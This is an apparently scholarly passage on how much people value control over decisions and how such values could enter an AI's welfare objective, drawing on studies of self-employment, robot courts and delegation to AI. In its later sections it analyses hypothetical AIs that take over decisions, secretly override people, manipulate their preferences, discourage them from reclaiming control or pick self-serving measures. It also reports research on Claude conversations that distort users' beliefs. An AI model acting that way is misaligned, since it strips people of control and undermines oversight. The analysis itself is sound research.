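Comparing only the year before the switch with the year after gives a gain of 1.06 points, about seven times the long-term estimate. Part of that gain is relief at leaving a job that had become unpleasant, and part fades. Hanglberger and Merz conclude that if self-employment brings procedural utility, people adapt to it.

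That conclusion is too firm. The long-term estimate of 0.15 has a 95% range from about −0.3 to 0.6, which includes both no effect and the original 0.59. Each of the years around the switch has only 107 to 141 observations. The results also changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, Hanglberger and Merz (2011) found that even the gain in the first three years was not significant once they allowed for the effects of changing jobs in general.

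People might react differently to losing independence than to gaining it. Hanglberger and Merz note that Benz and Frey found no fall in satisfaction among people who went from self-employment back to a job. But many of these people may have been escaping long hours or a failing business, and their relief could have hidden any unhappiness about losing control.

Fading satisfaction also doesn't show that people would give up their independence for little in return. The business owners in Hamilton's study earned less than employees even after ten years, and some of them may still have valued their freedom after it stopped making them noticeably happier.

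### Living under democracy

Political systems last much longer than experiments, so they give people more time to adapt. Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln analysed 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries and found that people supported democracy more the longer they had lived under it. About 8.5 extra years of democracy had the same effect as the difference between primary and secondary education, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time*. Fuchs-Schündeln said the effect was general and that autocracies also gained support over time. This is what we would expect if people rationalize, coming to approve of whatever system they have.

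Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2023), in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, reached a different conclusion, using surveys of about 560,000 people in 110 countries. They compared age groups within each country, counting the years each had lived under democracy since age six. If a country became a democracy 30 years ago, a 60-year-old has 30 such years and a 26-year-old has 20. Comparing the same age groups in other countries helps separate the effect of those ten extra years from the effect of being older.

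Ten more years of democracy increased support for democracy by about 4% of a standard deviation. Almost all of this increase came from democracies that had performed well, for instance by delivering growth and controlling corruption. Time spent in unsuccessful democracies did not significantly raise support, and successful autocracies did not gain support in the same way.

This pattern looks more like learning than sour grapes. If people approved of whatever they had, bad democracies and autocracies should have gained supporters too. But the pattern also suggests that people value democracy largely for its results, so it is weak evidence that they value having a say for its own sake. Most of the questions were about which system of government is best, including whether experts should make decisions instead of the government, and someone can think elections are the best system without caring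 much about her own vote.

Christopher Claassen found almost the reverse in 2020. Across 135 countries, support for democracy fell when countries became more democratic and rose when they became less so. That resembles reactance on a national scale, but the finding has not held up well. In a 2023 correction, *In the Mood for Democracy?*, Claassen acknowledged errors in the survey data. Tai, Hu and Solt, in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, found no support for the result once they allowed for uncertainty in measuring public opinion. *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change* found that the result depended on small coding choices, and concluded that democracy's effect on public support for it remains unsettled.

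People surveyed in autocracies may also be afraid to criticize the government, so approval that grows over time could mean that they have adapted or that they have learned what is safe to say.

### Feelings, wishes and prices

These studies measured how people felt or what they said they wanted, but none measured how much people would pay to get control back. That amount doesn't necessarily change in line with people's feelings or stated wants.

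Suppose a nurse has always chosen her own shifts. Her hospital gives the task to a scheduler, who happens to assign her the shifts she would have picked. Her hours are the same, so any loss comes from no longer choosing them.

| | Before | One month after | One year after | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Stated wish to choose her shifts (0 to 10) | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
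| What she would pay per month to choose | £20 | £20 | £20 | £20 |

Her satisfaction falls and then recovers. Her stated wish for control rises at first, as reactance theory predicts, then drops below where it began. Yet she would pay £20 a month throughout, or £2,400 over ten years. A researcher who assumed that the loss ended when her satisfaction recovered would count only the first three years, or £720.

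All three measures could be accurate. She may be as satisfied as before because she rarely thinks about the schedule, and she may tell the hospital she doesn't mind because complaining has got her nowhere. An offer to sell her the choice makes her think about it again, and she finds she still wants it.

The constant price would be good evidence that her preference had not adapted, but not that her life felt worse. If getting the choice back made her happier for only three years, as becoming self-employed seems to, she might keep paying £20 a month for something she had stopped noticing. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether welfare is feeling better or getting what one wants.

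The price she offers can also fall while she still wants control. If she had become helpless, she might be miserable yet offer nothing because she didn't believe the hospital would keep its side of the bargain. Researchers who looked only at the price would wrongly conclude that she no longer cared.

### A study that measures all three

An employer that lets staff choose their shifts could take that choice away from a random group. Researchers would pair each of them with a colleague of similar tastes who kept the choice, and both would work the same shifts. They would tell some people who lost the choice that the change was permanent and others that the employer might reverse it, to see whether the effect of certainty lasts. Including new staff who had never had the choice would help separate the pain of losing it from the effect of not having it.

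Everyone would report their satisfaction and their wishes before the change, a month later and then every year. Each time, they could also bid for the right to choose their shifts for the next month, under a random-price rule like the one Bartling and colleagues used to value lotteries. The researchers would carry out these sales for only a few randomly chosen people, so that the sales didn't undo the experiment, and would tell everyone this in advance. They would also ask people whether they believed the offer and whether they expected to get better shifts by choosing.

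Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups would take about 400 people in each, 40 times as many as Schulz had. The researchers would need to keep in touch with people who quit, since those who most hated losing the choice might be the first to leave. The decline among residents in Schulz's study is a reason not to take anything as important as company away from frail people. Studying changes that authorities are making anyway, such as the Swiss centralization reforms, would avoid some of the ethical problem, but researchers couldn't hold outcomes fixed.

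After three years, the employer could give the choice back to a random half of those who had lost it. Suppose the price they put on having the choice had dropped from £20 to £5 by then. If the price returned to £20 once they could choose again, the drop was probably adaptation to losing the choice. If it stayed at £5 after several months of choosing, they had more likely learned that they could do without the choice.

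## Measuring how people respond when an AI decides

If an AI had taken over the nurse's shifts instead of a human scheduler, she might have missed choosing them more, less or just as much. Any difference could have two sources:

V(AI) − V(human) = (E[u(x) | AI] − E[u(x) | human]) + (v(AI) − v(human))

The first bracket is how much better or worse she expects the AI's decisions to be. The second is how she feels about having a machine decide rather than a person, apart from the decisions themselves. When people prefer human judgment to an algorithm that does at least as well, psychologists call this algorithm aversion. That preference could come from either bracket, because people may not believe the algorithm does as well.

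Researchers could isolate the second bracket by having a human panel and an AI decide the same benefit claims separately, and keeping only the claims on which they agreed. They would tell the claimants that both had reached the same decision, then ask how much each claimant would pay to have the panel or the AI issue the official decision. The drawback is that a claimant may stop minding the AI once she knows a person has also looked at her case.

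Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to hiring algorithms*, used a choice that would suit such a test. Workers chose whether a manager or an algorithm would decide between hiring them and hiring someone else. Charging for one of the options would show how strong their preference was, but only if they believed they were equally likely to be hired either way.

### A hearing before a robot judge

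Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to judge imaginary legal cases. In the first experiment, 1,710 people read about John, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how each factor had affected the decision.

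On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair when the algorithm decided than when a human did. A hearing raised the rating by about 0.3 points, and so did a decision that people could understand. The gap between human and algorithm was not reliably larger for a prison sentence than for a camera.

A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case. The average fairness ratings were as follows.

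| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

When the algorithm held a hearing and the human judge didn't, the gap between them fell from about half a point to 0.29. When both held hearings, the gap was no smaller than when neither did. An algorithm that held a hearing and made a decision people could follow did about as well as a human judge who did neither.

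In the relational model, people value a hearing partly because it shows that an authority respects them, so a hearing before a machine might be worth less. Chen and colleagues found no reliable difference, but in both experiments the hearing added less for the algorithm than for a person, by 0.34 points in the first and 0.13 in the second. The average difference, weighted toward the larger experiment, is 0.17 points with a standard error of 0.09, which is borderline significant. A hearing before an AI probably helps, but perhaps not as much as one before a person.

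Even the figures for the human judge don't isolate v, the non-instrumental value of a hearing. Participants read that the hearing let the judge or algorithm assess John's credibility and emotions, so it could have affected the decision. The group without a hearing read that other people sometimes got one, so some of the apparent benefit may come from avoiding the insult of a refusal, as in the experiments by Hildreth and colleagues.

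### Why people think the algorithm less fair

The researchers also asked how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had had a good chance to speak. They then estimated how much of the fairness gap in the second experiment each belief explained.

| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29% |
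| Thoroughness | 27% |
| Understanding of John's perspective | 12% |
| John's chance to speak | 2% |

If these estimates are right, more than half the gap comes from doubts about the quality of the decisions, which belong mostly in the first bracket of the equation. People who read about the algorithm had these doubts even though they read that it predicted the relevant risks very accurately, just as the other group read about the judges. Better evidence of accuracy might therefore shrink the gap.

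The 2% doesn't mean that people care little about voice, because John was as likely to get a hearing from the algorithm as from the judge. His chance to speak could explain the gap only if people thought speaking to a machine hardly counted, and apparently most didn't think so.

The estimates also rely on an assumption that Chen and colleagues call strong and say nobody can verify empirically. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may call it inaccurate, careless and unfair without any of these opinions causing another. The researchers adjusted for people's trust in legal authorities, which is not the same as their attitude to AI.

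### Human reviewers and reasons

Most proposals for AI in court keep a human judge who sees the algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants. The arrangement eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human barely reviewed the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people saw decisions made by a human and an AI together much as they saw purely human ones.

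People may value having a person take responsibility for the decision, in which case even a brief review gives them something they want. Or they may assume that the reviewer would catch a serious mistake, which a judge who spends a minute on each case probably won't do. The higher rating would then reflect a false belief about outcomes. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. Cohen saw a similar danger in sham hearings at work. In both cases, people may report that a procedure is fair even though it leaves them worse off.

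Giving reasons can also raise fairness ratings. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) had 4,250 people in Germany read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother applying for a daycare place and a student applying for a master's degree. Either officials or an automated system decided each case. Participants saw no reasons, a bare statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations, a list of the general criteria, or an explanation of how the criteria applied to the person's case.

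Decisions seemed fairer when they came with reasons specific to the case than with general criteria or no reasons. Specific reasons helped automated decisions more than human ones, and sometimes effectively closed the gap in perceived fairness between them. In the robot-court experiments, making the decision easier to follow helped humans and algorithms about equally. But that treatment explained how a system weighs evidence in general, while case-specific reasons explain why it refused a particular person.

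Reasons are also useful. One version told people what would have changed the decision, which could help a rejected student apply successfully next time. A test of whether people value reasons for their own sake would need a decision that nobody could appeal, with no chance to apply again.

### Giving a decision to an AI

These experiments asked people to judge decisions about someone else. When people have a decision of their own to make, many would rather give it to an AI than to another person.

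In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments with real payoffs, one on hiring and one on forecasting. They asked each participant separately about delegating to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The researchers concluded that apparent algorithm aversion may be mostly a general wish to decide for oneself.

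The comparison is good evidence that people do not especially distrust machines in these tasks. It is weaker evidence that they want to decide for themselves, because overconfidence would also make them delegate too little to both people and machines. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time but thinks she is right 75% of the time would turn down an AI that is right 70% of the time, even if she places no value on control. To rule out overconfidence, researchers have to account for each person's beliefs about her own performance, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did when their participants could hire an algorithm.

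On Neri and Rommeswinkel's account, people dislike having someone else's preferences determine their outcome. This could explain the preference for the AI over the human, if people think an AI has no preferences. But Ferreira and colleagues did not find this preference when they replaced the human agent in the delegation game with a program. This may be because the program chose its effort at random and nobody had reason to think it would do a better job than a person.

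### Moral decisions, with and without consequences

In the first experiment of *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), people were more willing to leave a moral decision to an AI than to another person. The 800 participants chose between two real donations, $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven. They could also delegate the choice, but would then never learn the result. When the alternative was an AI, 17% delegated, compared with about 7% when it was another participant.

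A second experiment, with German and American samples, compared real donations, which the researchers paid out for one participant in ten, with imaginary ones.

| Share who delegated | To an AI | To another participant |
|---|---|---|
| Real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Imaginary donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

The preference for the AI was 14 percentage points when the donation was real, but only 5 when it was imaginary. So studies of imaginary choices may underestimate how readily people hand decisions to an AI. In both cases, however, at least 70% kept the decision for themselves.

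Hüholt and Szech think people delegate to escape responsibility and persuade themselves that the AI is good at moral decisions. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its abilities at 2.81 on a five-point scale when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. When the alternative was another person, participants rated AI at 2.47 either way. These ratings fit the explanation, but the differences are small.

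People who kept a decision had to make it only if it was real, so delegating a real donation saved effort as well as responsibility. Effort alone can't explain why people became less willing to delegate to another participant, but it may have contributed to the rise in delegation to AI.

Participants' explanations fit the idea that they trusted the AI better than the idea that they wanted to avoid blame. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, while 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% said the person would make a better decision and 44% mentioned handing over responsibility. Hüholt and Szech would reply that believing in the AI is a way to justify delegating. They could test this by telling every participant how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants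 who had decided for themselves, so there was no obvious reason to expect better moral judgment from it than from them.

### Trading control for better results

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments, with 841 participants in all, on how people weigh control against better outcomes. In the first, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each adviser offered a return of 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the investor or invested the money automatically. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

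Investors had no significant overall preference between the algorithm and the human expert. Raising the algorithm's return from 3% to 21% moved the average rating towards it by 2.40 points, while giving investors the final say moved the rating by 0.50. The same changes for the human expert moved the rating towards the expert by 2.13 and 0.67 points.

The researchers concluded that control had only a modest effect compared with returns. But an 18-point difference in returns is enormous, and a smaller one would have made control look more important. If preferences change evenly with returns, the final say over the algorithm was worth as much as

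(0.50 / 2.40) × 18 = 3.75

extra percentage points of return. For the human expert, the figure is 5.7. These are large amounts when the average return on the stock market is about 10%, although they are rough and participants were only imagining the investment. The final say is also useful, since an investor can use it to refuse a bad investment, so not all of this is v.

In another experiment, participants had £1 to invest, with real consequences. Across all three experiments, which covered dating as well as investment, people showed little sign of avoiding algorithms by default. They cared about both control and results but weighed them differently depending on the context, so a single estimate of how much people value control over an AI would be misleading.

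### Choosing the algorithm but disliking its decision

People may also want an algorithm to make decisions about them. In an online experiment by Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan, over 60% of participants preferred to have an algorithm, rather than a human, redistribute earnings between people. Yet participants rated human decisions more favourably, and their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and ideas of fairness.

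So the same people can prefer an algorithm before a decision and dislike its decision afterwards. Researchers would reach opposite conclusions about whether the algorithm was better for these people depending on whether they relied only on choices or only on ratings.

Ratings may also depend more on the result than on the decision-maker. Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu studied how online workers judged an algorithm that decided who would receive a valuable work qualification. Workers thought it fairer when it decided in their favour, and this mattered more than whether they were told it was heavily biased against particular groups. In the robot-court experiments, John lost every case, so differences in outcome couldn't distort the comparison. But the experiments therefore can't show how people would compare a human and an AI that had both ruled in their favour.

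### From single decisions to standing authority

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 Americans who had used AI how much of a task they would want it to do. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, which ranged from booking travel to coping with distress. Respondents wanted the AI to do the whole task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They wanted it to do none of the task in 32% of cases involving mental health, compared with 10% of those involving travel.

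The strongest predictor was trust in the AI. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it, but this may be because they enjoy the activities, not because they want control. Translating a letter, for example, involves more work than decision-making, so someone who hands it over may give up very little control.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep some involvement or the final say. One participant wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say, while 66% asked for help or collaboration. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so some people may have assumed they could overrule it. But collaboration is not the same as decision control, and the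 answers don't show how many people would insist on having that control.

None of these studies had participants live under an AI with continuing authority over them. The robot-court experiments come closest, because John lived in a state where an algorithm made all the bail decisions, but participants only read about one decision. The delegation experiments, like the earlier ones without AI, covered only particular decisions. Someone who is happy to let an AI choose one donation might object if it chose all her donations for the next ten years.

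Household shopping would allow a longer test with low stakes. Volunteers could let either an AI or a human assistant spend a fixed budget for six months. The researchers would randomly assign the assistant to ask for approval each time, act alone but let people cancel the arrangement, or act alone with no option to cancel. They would match the purchases across the groups and regularly ask what people would pay to have the final say. If those who couldn't cancel would pay more, that would suggest they minded the loss of authority, provided they expected the same purchases either way. Comparing the AI with the human assistant would show whether people minded it more when the assistant was an AI.

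## Putting measured preferences into an AI's welfare objective

Suppose researchers had run all these tests, and an AI knew what each person would pay to make a given decision herself. It would still need a rule for using those figures. The simplest rule adds the value of the procedure to the value of the outcome and sums over everyone:

W = Σᵢ (E[uᵢ(x) | p] + vᵢ(p))

Here i stands for each person, and a welfare-maximizing AI picks the procedure p that makes W largest. Picking p includes picking who decides.

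Suppose a decision affects only one person. The option she would choose is worth 100 to her, and the option the AI would choose is worth 110. If we set v to zero when the AI decides, she should decide only if deciding for herself is worth more than 10 to her. Laboratory estimates fall on both sides of 10. A premium of 5%, roughly the average when people chose between equally good lotteries, adds 5, so the AI should decide. The premium of about 17% from the delegation game adds about 17, so she should decide.

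If the AI's choice were worth 130, neither premium would be large enough to keep the decision with the person. An AI that kept getting better at choosing would therefore take over more and more decisions, even if people wanted to make those decisions as much as ever.

### Three views of welfare

The premium is what a person would pay to decide for herself, and whether it belongs in W depends on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasant experience, v is only how much better she feels for having decided. Suppose she would pay 12 to decide, but deciding would make her feel only 4 better. Her own choice is then worth 104, less than the 110 from the AI's choice, so the AI should decide. Secretly overriding her would be better still, because she would keep the good feeling and get the better outcome, for a total of 114. Many people would think this wrongs her, but on this view she is no worse off.

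If welfare is getting what one wants, the 12 counts in full, and her own choice scores higher, 112 to 110. Secretly overriding her no longer helps, because she wanted to decide, not just to feel as if she had. But this definition also counts what someone pays to decide out of duty, even though deciding may not make her better off.

A third view is that welfare consists of a list of goods, including health, friendship and autonomy. Freundt and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill, who called liberty "one of the elements of wellbeing". On this view, autonomy could add 15 to the welfare of someone who would pay nothing for it. Somebody has to choose that number, because neither the person's willingness to pay nor any experiment can determine it.

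### The trouble with an average

Suppose that among 100 people, 54 would pay 15 to decide, 19 would pay nothing, and 27 would pay 10 to avoid deciding. This split matches the experiment with equally good lotteries. The amounts are invented, but their average, 5.4, is close to the real one. If each person's own choice is again worth 100 and the AI's is worth 110, the totals are as follows.

| Who decides | Total welfare |
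|---|---|
| Everyone decides for themselves | 10,540 |
| The AI decides for everyone | 11,000 |
| Only those who would pay 15 decide for themselves | 11,270 |

An AI that used the average price people put on choosing for themselves would decide for everyone, and the 54 people who most wanted to choose would each be 5 worse off than if they had chosen. The AI can't easily identify them, because age, income and questionnaires about autonomy did not predict what people would pay to choose. It would have to measure each person's price or let each person decide whether to choose or delegate.

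### From one choice to a whole life

An AI with standing authority over someone's life would make thousands of decisions, some very unlike a choice between lotteries. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a single numerical score suits only narrow contexts, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. Someone choosing a career may have no settled view of how much salary her independence is worth. An AI that assigned it a number anyway might steer her towards one career before she had formed a preference. Tan and colleagues also warn that preferences learned in one context are unlikely to carry over to others.

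Adding up the values a person places on controlling single decisions can give the wrong total, even when each value is correct. Suppose an AI would make each of 1,000 decisions better for her by 10 units of welfare. If losing control of each decision lowers her welfare by 5, she gains 5,000 by handing them all over. But control may matter more to her as she has less of it. If the loss rises steadily from 5 for the first decision to 15 for the last, it averages 10, and handing over all 1,000 gains her nothing. She would do best to hand over half, for a gain of 1,250. An experiment that took away only one decision would measure a loss of 5 in both cases.

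### Counting the benefits of control twice

Suppose a woman would pay 17 to decide for herself, but 12 of that is for the convenience of fitting the decision around her own plans. If the AI has already included this convenience in the 100 it assigns to her choice, adding the full 17 counts the convenience twice. Only the remaining 5 belongs in v, so the AI should decide.

Offering people options they like equally avoids this mistake, but an AI that learned v by watching people's ordinary choices couldn't control which options they had. It might attribute to v whatever it couldn't otherwise explain. Freundt and colleagues note that economists have often treated the low earnings of the self-employed this way.

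The opposite mistake is to leave out the value of control as protection against a bad AI. A person who can catch some of the AI's errors benefits from being able to overrule it, just as a patient does with her doctor. An AI that overestimated its own judgment would overlook this benefit.

### Hearings and high ratings

If the AI measured v by how fair people said its procedures were, it could easily raise W by holding a hearing for everyone before every decision and ignoring what they said, much as Cohen feared employers would. Some of the benefit might be real, but some might rest on a false hope of influencing the AI. A better measure would be how people rate the hearings once they know how little they affect the AI's decisions.

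High ratings can hide harm in ordinary AI use too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1% of those about software development.

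The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms. Ratings were above average even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, often because those users had noticed and regretted it. Some had sent messages written by the AI and later said things like "it wasn't me". So the ratings reflected only the harm that people recognized.

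This evidence is limited because users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI. If so, the users got what they wanted, and whether that harmed them depends partly on which view of welfare is right.

### Changing what people want

An AI could also raise W by changing how much people care about control. Where we set the zero for v determines whether making them care more or less would raise W.

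Suppose making a decision herself is worth 15 to a woman. We can count that 15 as a benefit when she decides, or as a loss when the AI decides.

| | She decides | The AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Having control counts as a benefit | 115 | 110 |
| Lacking control counts as a loss | 100 | 95 |

Either way, she should decide, because the total is 5 higher when she does. Now suppose the AI could persuade her not to care who decides, perhaps by making its authority look permanent. Her choice would then be worth 100 and the AI's 110 under both counts. If control counts as a benefit, the best available total falls from 115 to 110, so the AI has no reason to persuade her. It would gain by making her enjoy control more. If the lack of control counts as a loss, the best total rises from 100 to 110, so the AI has a reason to persuade her. We can't determine which count is correct from experiments on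 decision rights, because they measure only the difference between having control and lacking it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied the general problem of an AI whose actions change what people want. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each later one +100. An AI that adds up the scores Bob gives at each step gets a total of 0 after two steps and +100 after three.

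They also proved a more general result for simple cases in which a change in someone's preferences is irreversible. If the change raises the average score in the long run, an AI that looks far enough ahead will always have a reason to cause it. Suppose that persuading the woman not to care about control lowers the total score by 60, and that each later decision then adds 10 more than it would have. Persuading her raises the total if there are more than six later decisions, so an AI with standing authority has a stronger incentive to change her than one that decides only once. Making the AI short-sighted isn't a complete solution, because some harmful influence raises the score immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets attention right away but later loses the reader's trust.

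Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for which of a person's preferences an AI should satisfy.

| Preferences the AI counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | The AI may change them to make them easier to satisfy |
| Those she ends up with | Her earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Those she starts with | The AI may stop her changing her mind, or make her later self miserable |
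| Those she would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Those she has at each moment, as long as the AI doesn't affect how they develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | The AI ignores later harm and is less capable |
| One set that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgment, and the AI may still push her away from that set |
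| Every set she could come to have, with the AI acting only if it is at least as good as inaction by all of them | Inaction may be the only option left |

They concluded that every rule either risks influencing people in ways they wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. Their deliberately simple examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. They also assumed that the AI already knew what people wanted and how its actions would change that, so measuring v better would not remove the problem.

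### Letting the AI choose the measure

Measures of v can disagree, so an AI that chose among them could favour its own plans. An AI that scheduled the nurse's shifts, for instance, would score better if it measured v by her job satisfaction, which recovered, than by the amount she would pay to choose her own shifts, which didn't fall.

Asking each person which evidence the AI should use is only a partial solution. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose between pairs of lotteries and write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. An AI given 13 of a person's past choices correctly predicted 74% of their later ones. An AI given only the person's instructions predicted 71%, and an AI given just two past choices did as well. Participants also decided which of the two AIs would choose for them, but they picked the more accurate one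 no more often than by chance. The decision often made little difference, since the two were equally accurate for about a quarter of participants.

When the choices and the instructions pointed to different answers, Claude was more likely than OpenAI's GPT to follow the instructions. The model a person uses can therefore affect which evidence of her preferences counts, without anyone deciding that it should.

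Ellis and Huang could check both AIs against what people later chose, but v has no similar check because people disagree about what it should measure. Tan and colleagues propose that the people an AI affects should agree on the standards it follows. Those people could decide in advance what v measures and give someone other than the AI the power to change it.

### Four policies

Suppose three people each get outcomes worth 100 when they choose for themselves and 110 when the AI chooses for them. Ann would pay 15 to decide. Beth, who has rarely decided anything, would pay 2 now but 12 after some practice. Carol would pay 10 not to decide. If all three know how good the AI is, four possible policies have these results.

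| Policy | Ann | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh procedural preferences like any others | Decides | AI decides | AI decides |
| Correct them for adaptation | Decides | Decides | AI decides |
| Treat control as a constraint | Decides | Decides | Decides |
| Let people delegate and take control back | Decides | Delegates for now | Delegates |

The first policy uses people's preferences as they are. It doesn't force decisions on Carol, and it lets the AI take over a decision when the stakes are high, for instance when the AI could find a life-saving treatment that a patient would have missed. But it also lets small gains to many people outweigh a large loss to one. Suppose control over a decision is worth 600 to Ann, and taking it from her would bring 1,000 other people a benefit of 1 each. Taking over would raise W by 400, so under this policy the AI should do it. The policy also relies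 entirely on figures that the AI may be able to influence.

Correcting for adaptation would stop the AI from giving the least say to those who have always had the least. Tan and colleagues discuss satisfying the preferences people would have if they were better informed, which seems right for Beth if practice has shown her what deciding is like. That approach doesn't help if practice has changed her values, because then her preferences before and after are equally well informed. The main objection is that an AI with the power to correct preferences could ignore any inconvenient one by calling it adapted.

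Under a constraint, the AI chooses the best option that leaves certain decisions to people, no matter how much it could gain by making them itself. It doesn't need to measure v, and it gains nothing by lowering v, because the limit holds whatever people want. The fifth of the eight rules Carroll and colleagues compared is similar, but it limits influence over preferences instead of control over decisions. That rule left the AI nothing to do in most of their examples. A limit on control could be less restrictive because the AI could still give advice, though advice can also be manipulative.

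The constraint doesn't limit how much welfare can be lost. If the AI's choice were worth 1,000, Ann would still get only 100. The constraint also makes Carol decide, and if she may waive it, it becomes a form of delegation. It also can't give everyone control over a shared decision. A town can build a new road in only one place, so each resident can have at most a vote.

The fourth policy lets people sort themselves, so the AI doesn't have to estimate anyone's v. It also suits people who want an AI to do the work without taking charge. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, 48% of written answers asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result. Yet they cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which most Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study of 51 daily chatbot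 users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, suggests that people may turn to AI partly because it makes them feel more able to act, though it distinguishes this feeling from AI's actual effects on their lives.

The right to take back control may mean little in practice. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that someone who makes the final choice over whether to use an AI's output doesn't necessarily control the resulting action, because she also needs to be able to revise her earlier instructions. Sharma and colleagues found users who asked the AI what to do at every step, and some who said they couldn't think for themselves. They were free to stop at any time, but that freedom may have given them little protection.

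The AI must also have no incentive to influence whether people delegate. If it scores 110 when it decides and 100 when Beth does, it gains by discouraging her from taking the decision back. Tan and colleagues discuss an AI that compares outcomes only within a situation. It would help Beth choose well if she kept the decision and choose well for her if she delegated, but it would not rank one situation above the other. They say it is unclear how to build such an AI at scale. Such an AI would also no longer maximize W, because W ranks the two situations.

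For personal decisions, delegation still looks like the best of the four policies, because it doesn't depend on one estimate of v and people can undo some of their mistakes. But this is a judgment about which errors are worst, and evidence could change it.

### Where evidence runs out

Researchers could measure how much people value control as they hand over more decisions, whether practice at deciding makes them value it more, and how often people who delegate later take control back. If almost nobody took it back even after the AI had chosen badly, the right to do so would offer little protection, and the case for a constraint would be stronger. If people like Beth soon tried deciding for themselves and kept doing it, there would be less need for an AI to correct their preferences.

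No experiment can show whether we should count Beth's preference from before practice or the one from after, or whether gains to 1,000 people justify taking a decision away from Ann. Experiments also can't show whether it is better to want control and have it than never to want it.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same figures can describe influence that seems wrong or desirable, depending on what the figures represent. Suppose the −100 is a child's first month of piano lessons, which she hates, and each later +100 is the pleasure she takes in playing. An AI that pushes her through the first month changes what she wants, as the other AI did with Bob, and the scores are the same. Most of us would call the piano lessons education and Bob's case manipulation, but an AI that saw only the scores could not tell them apart.
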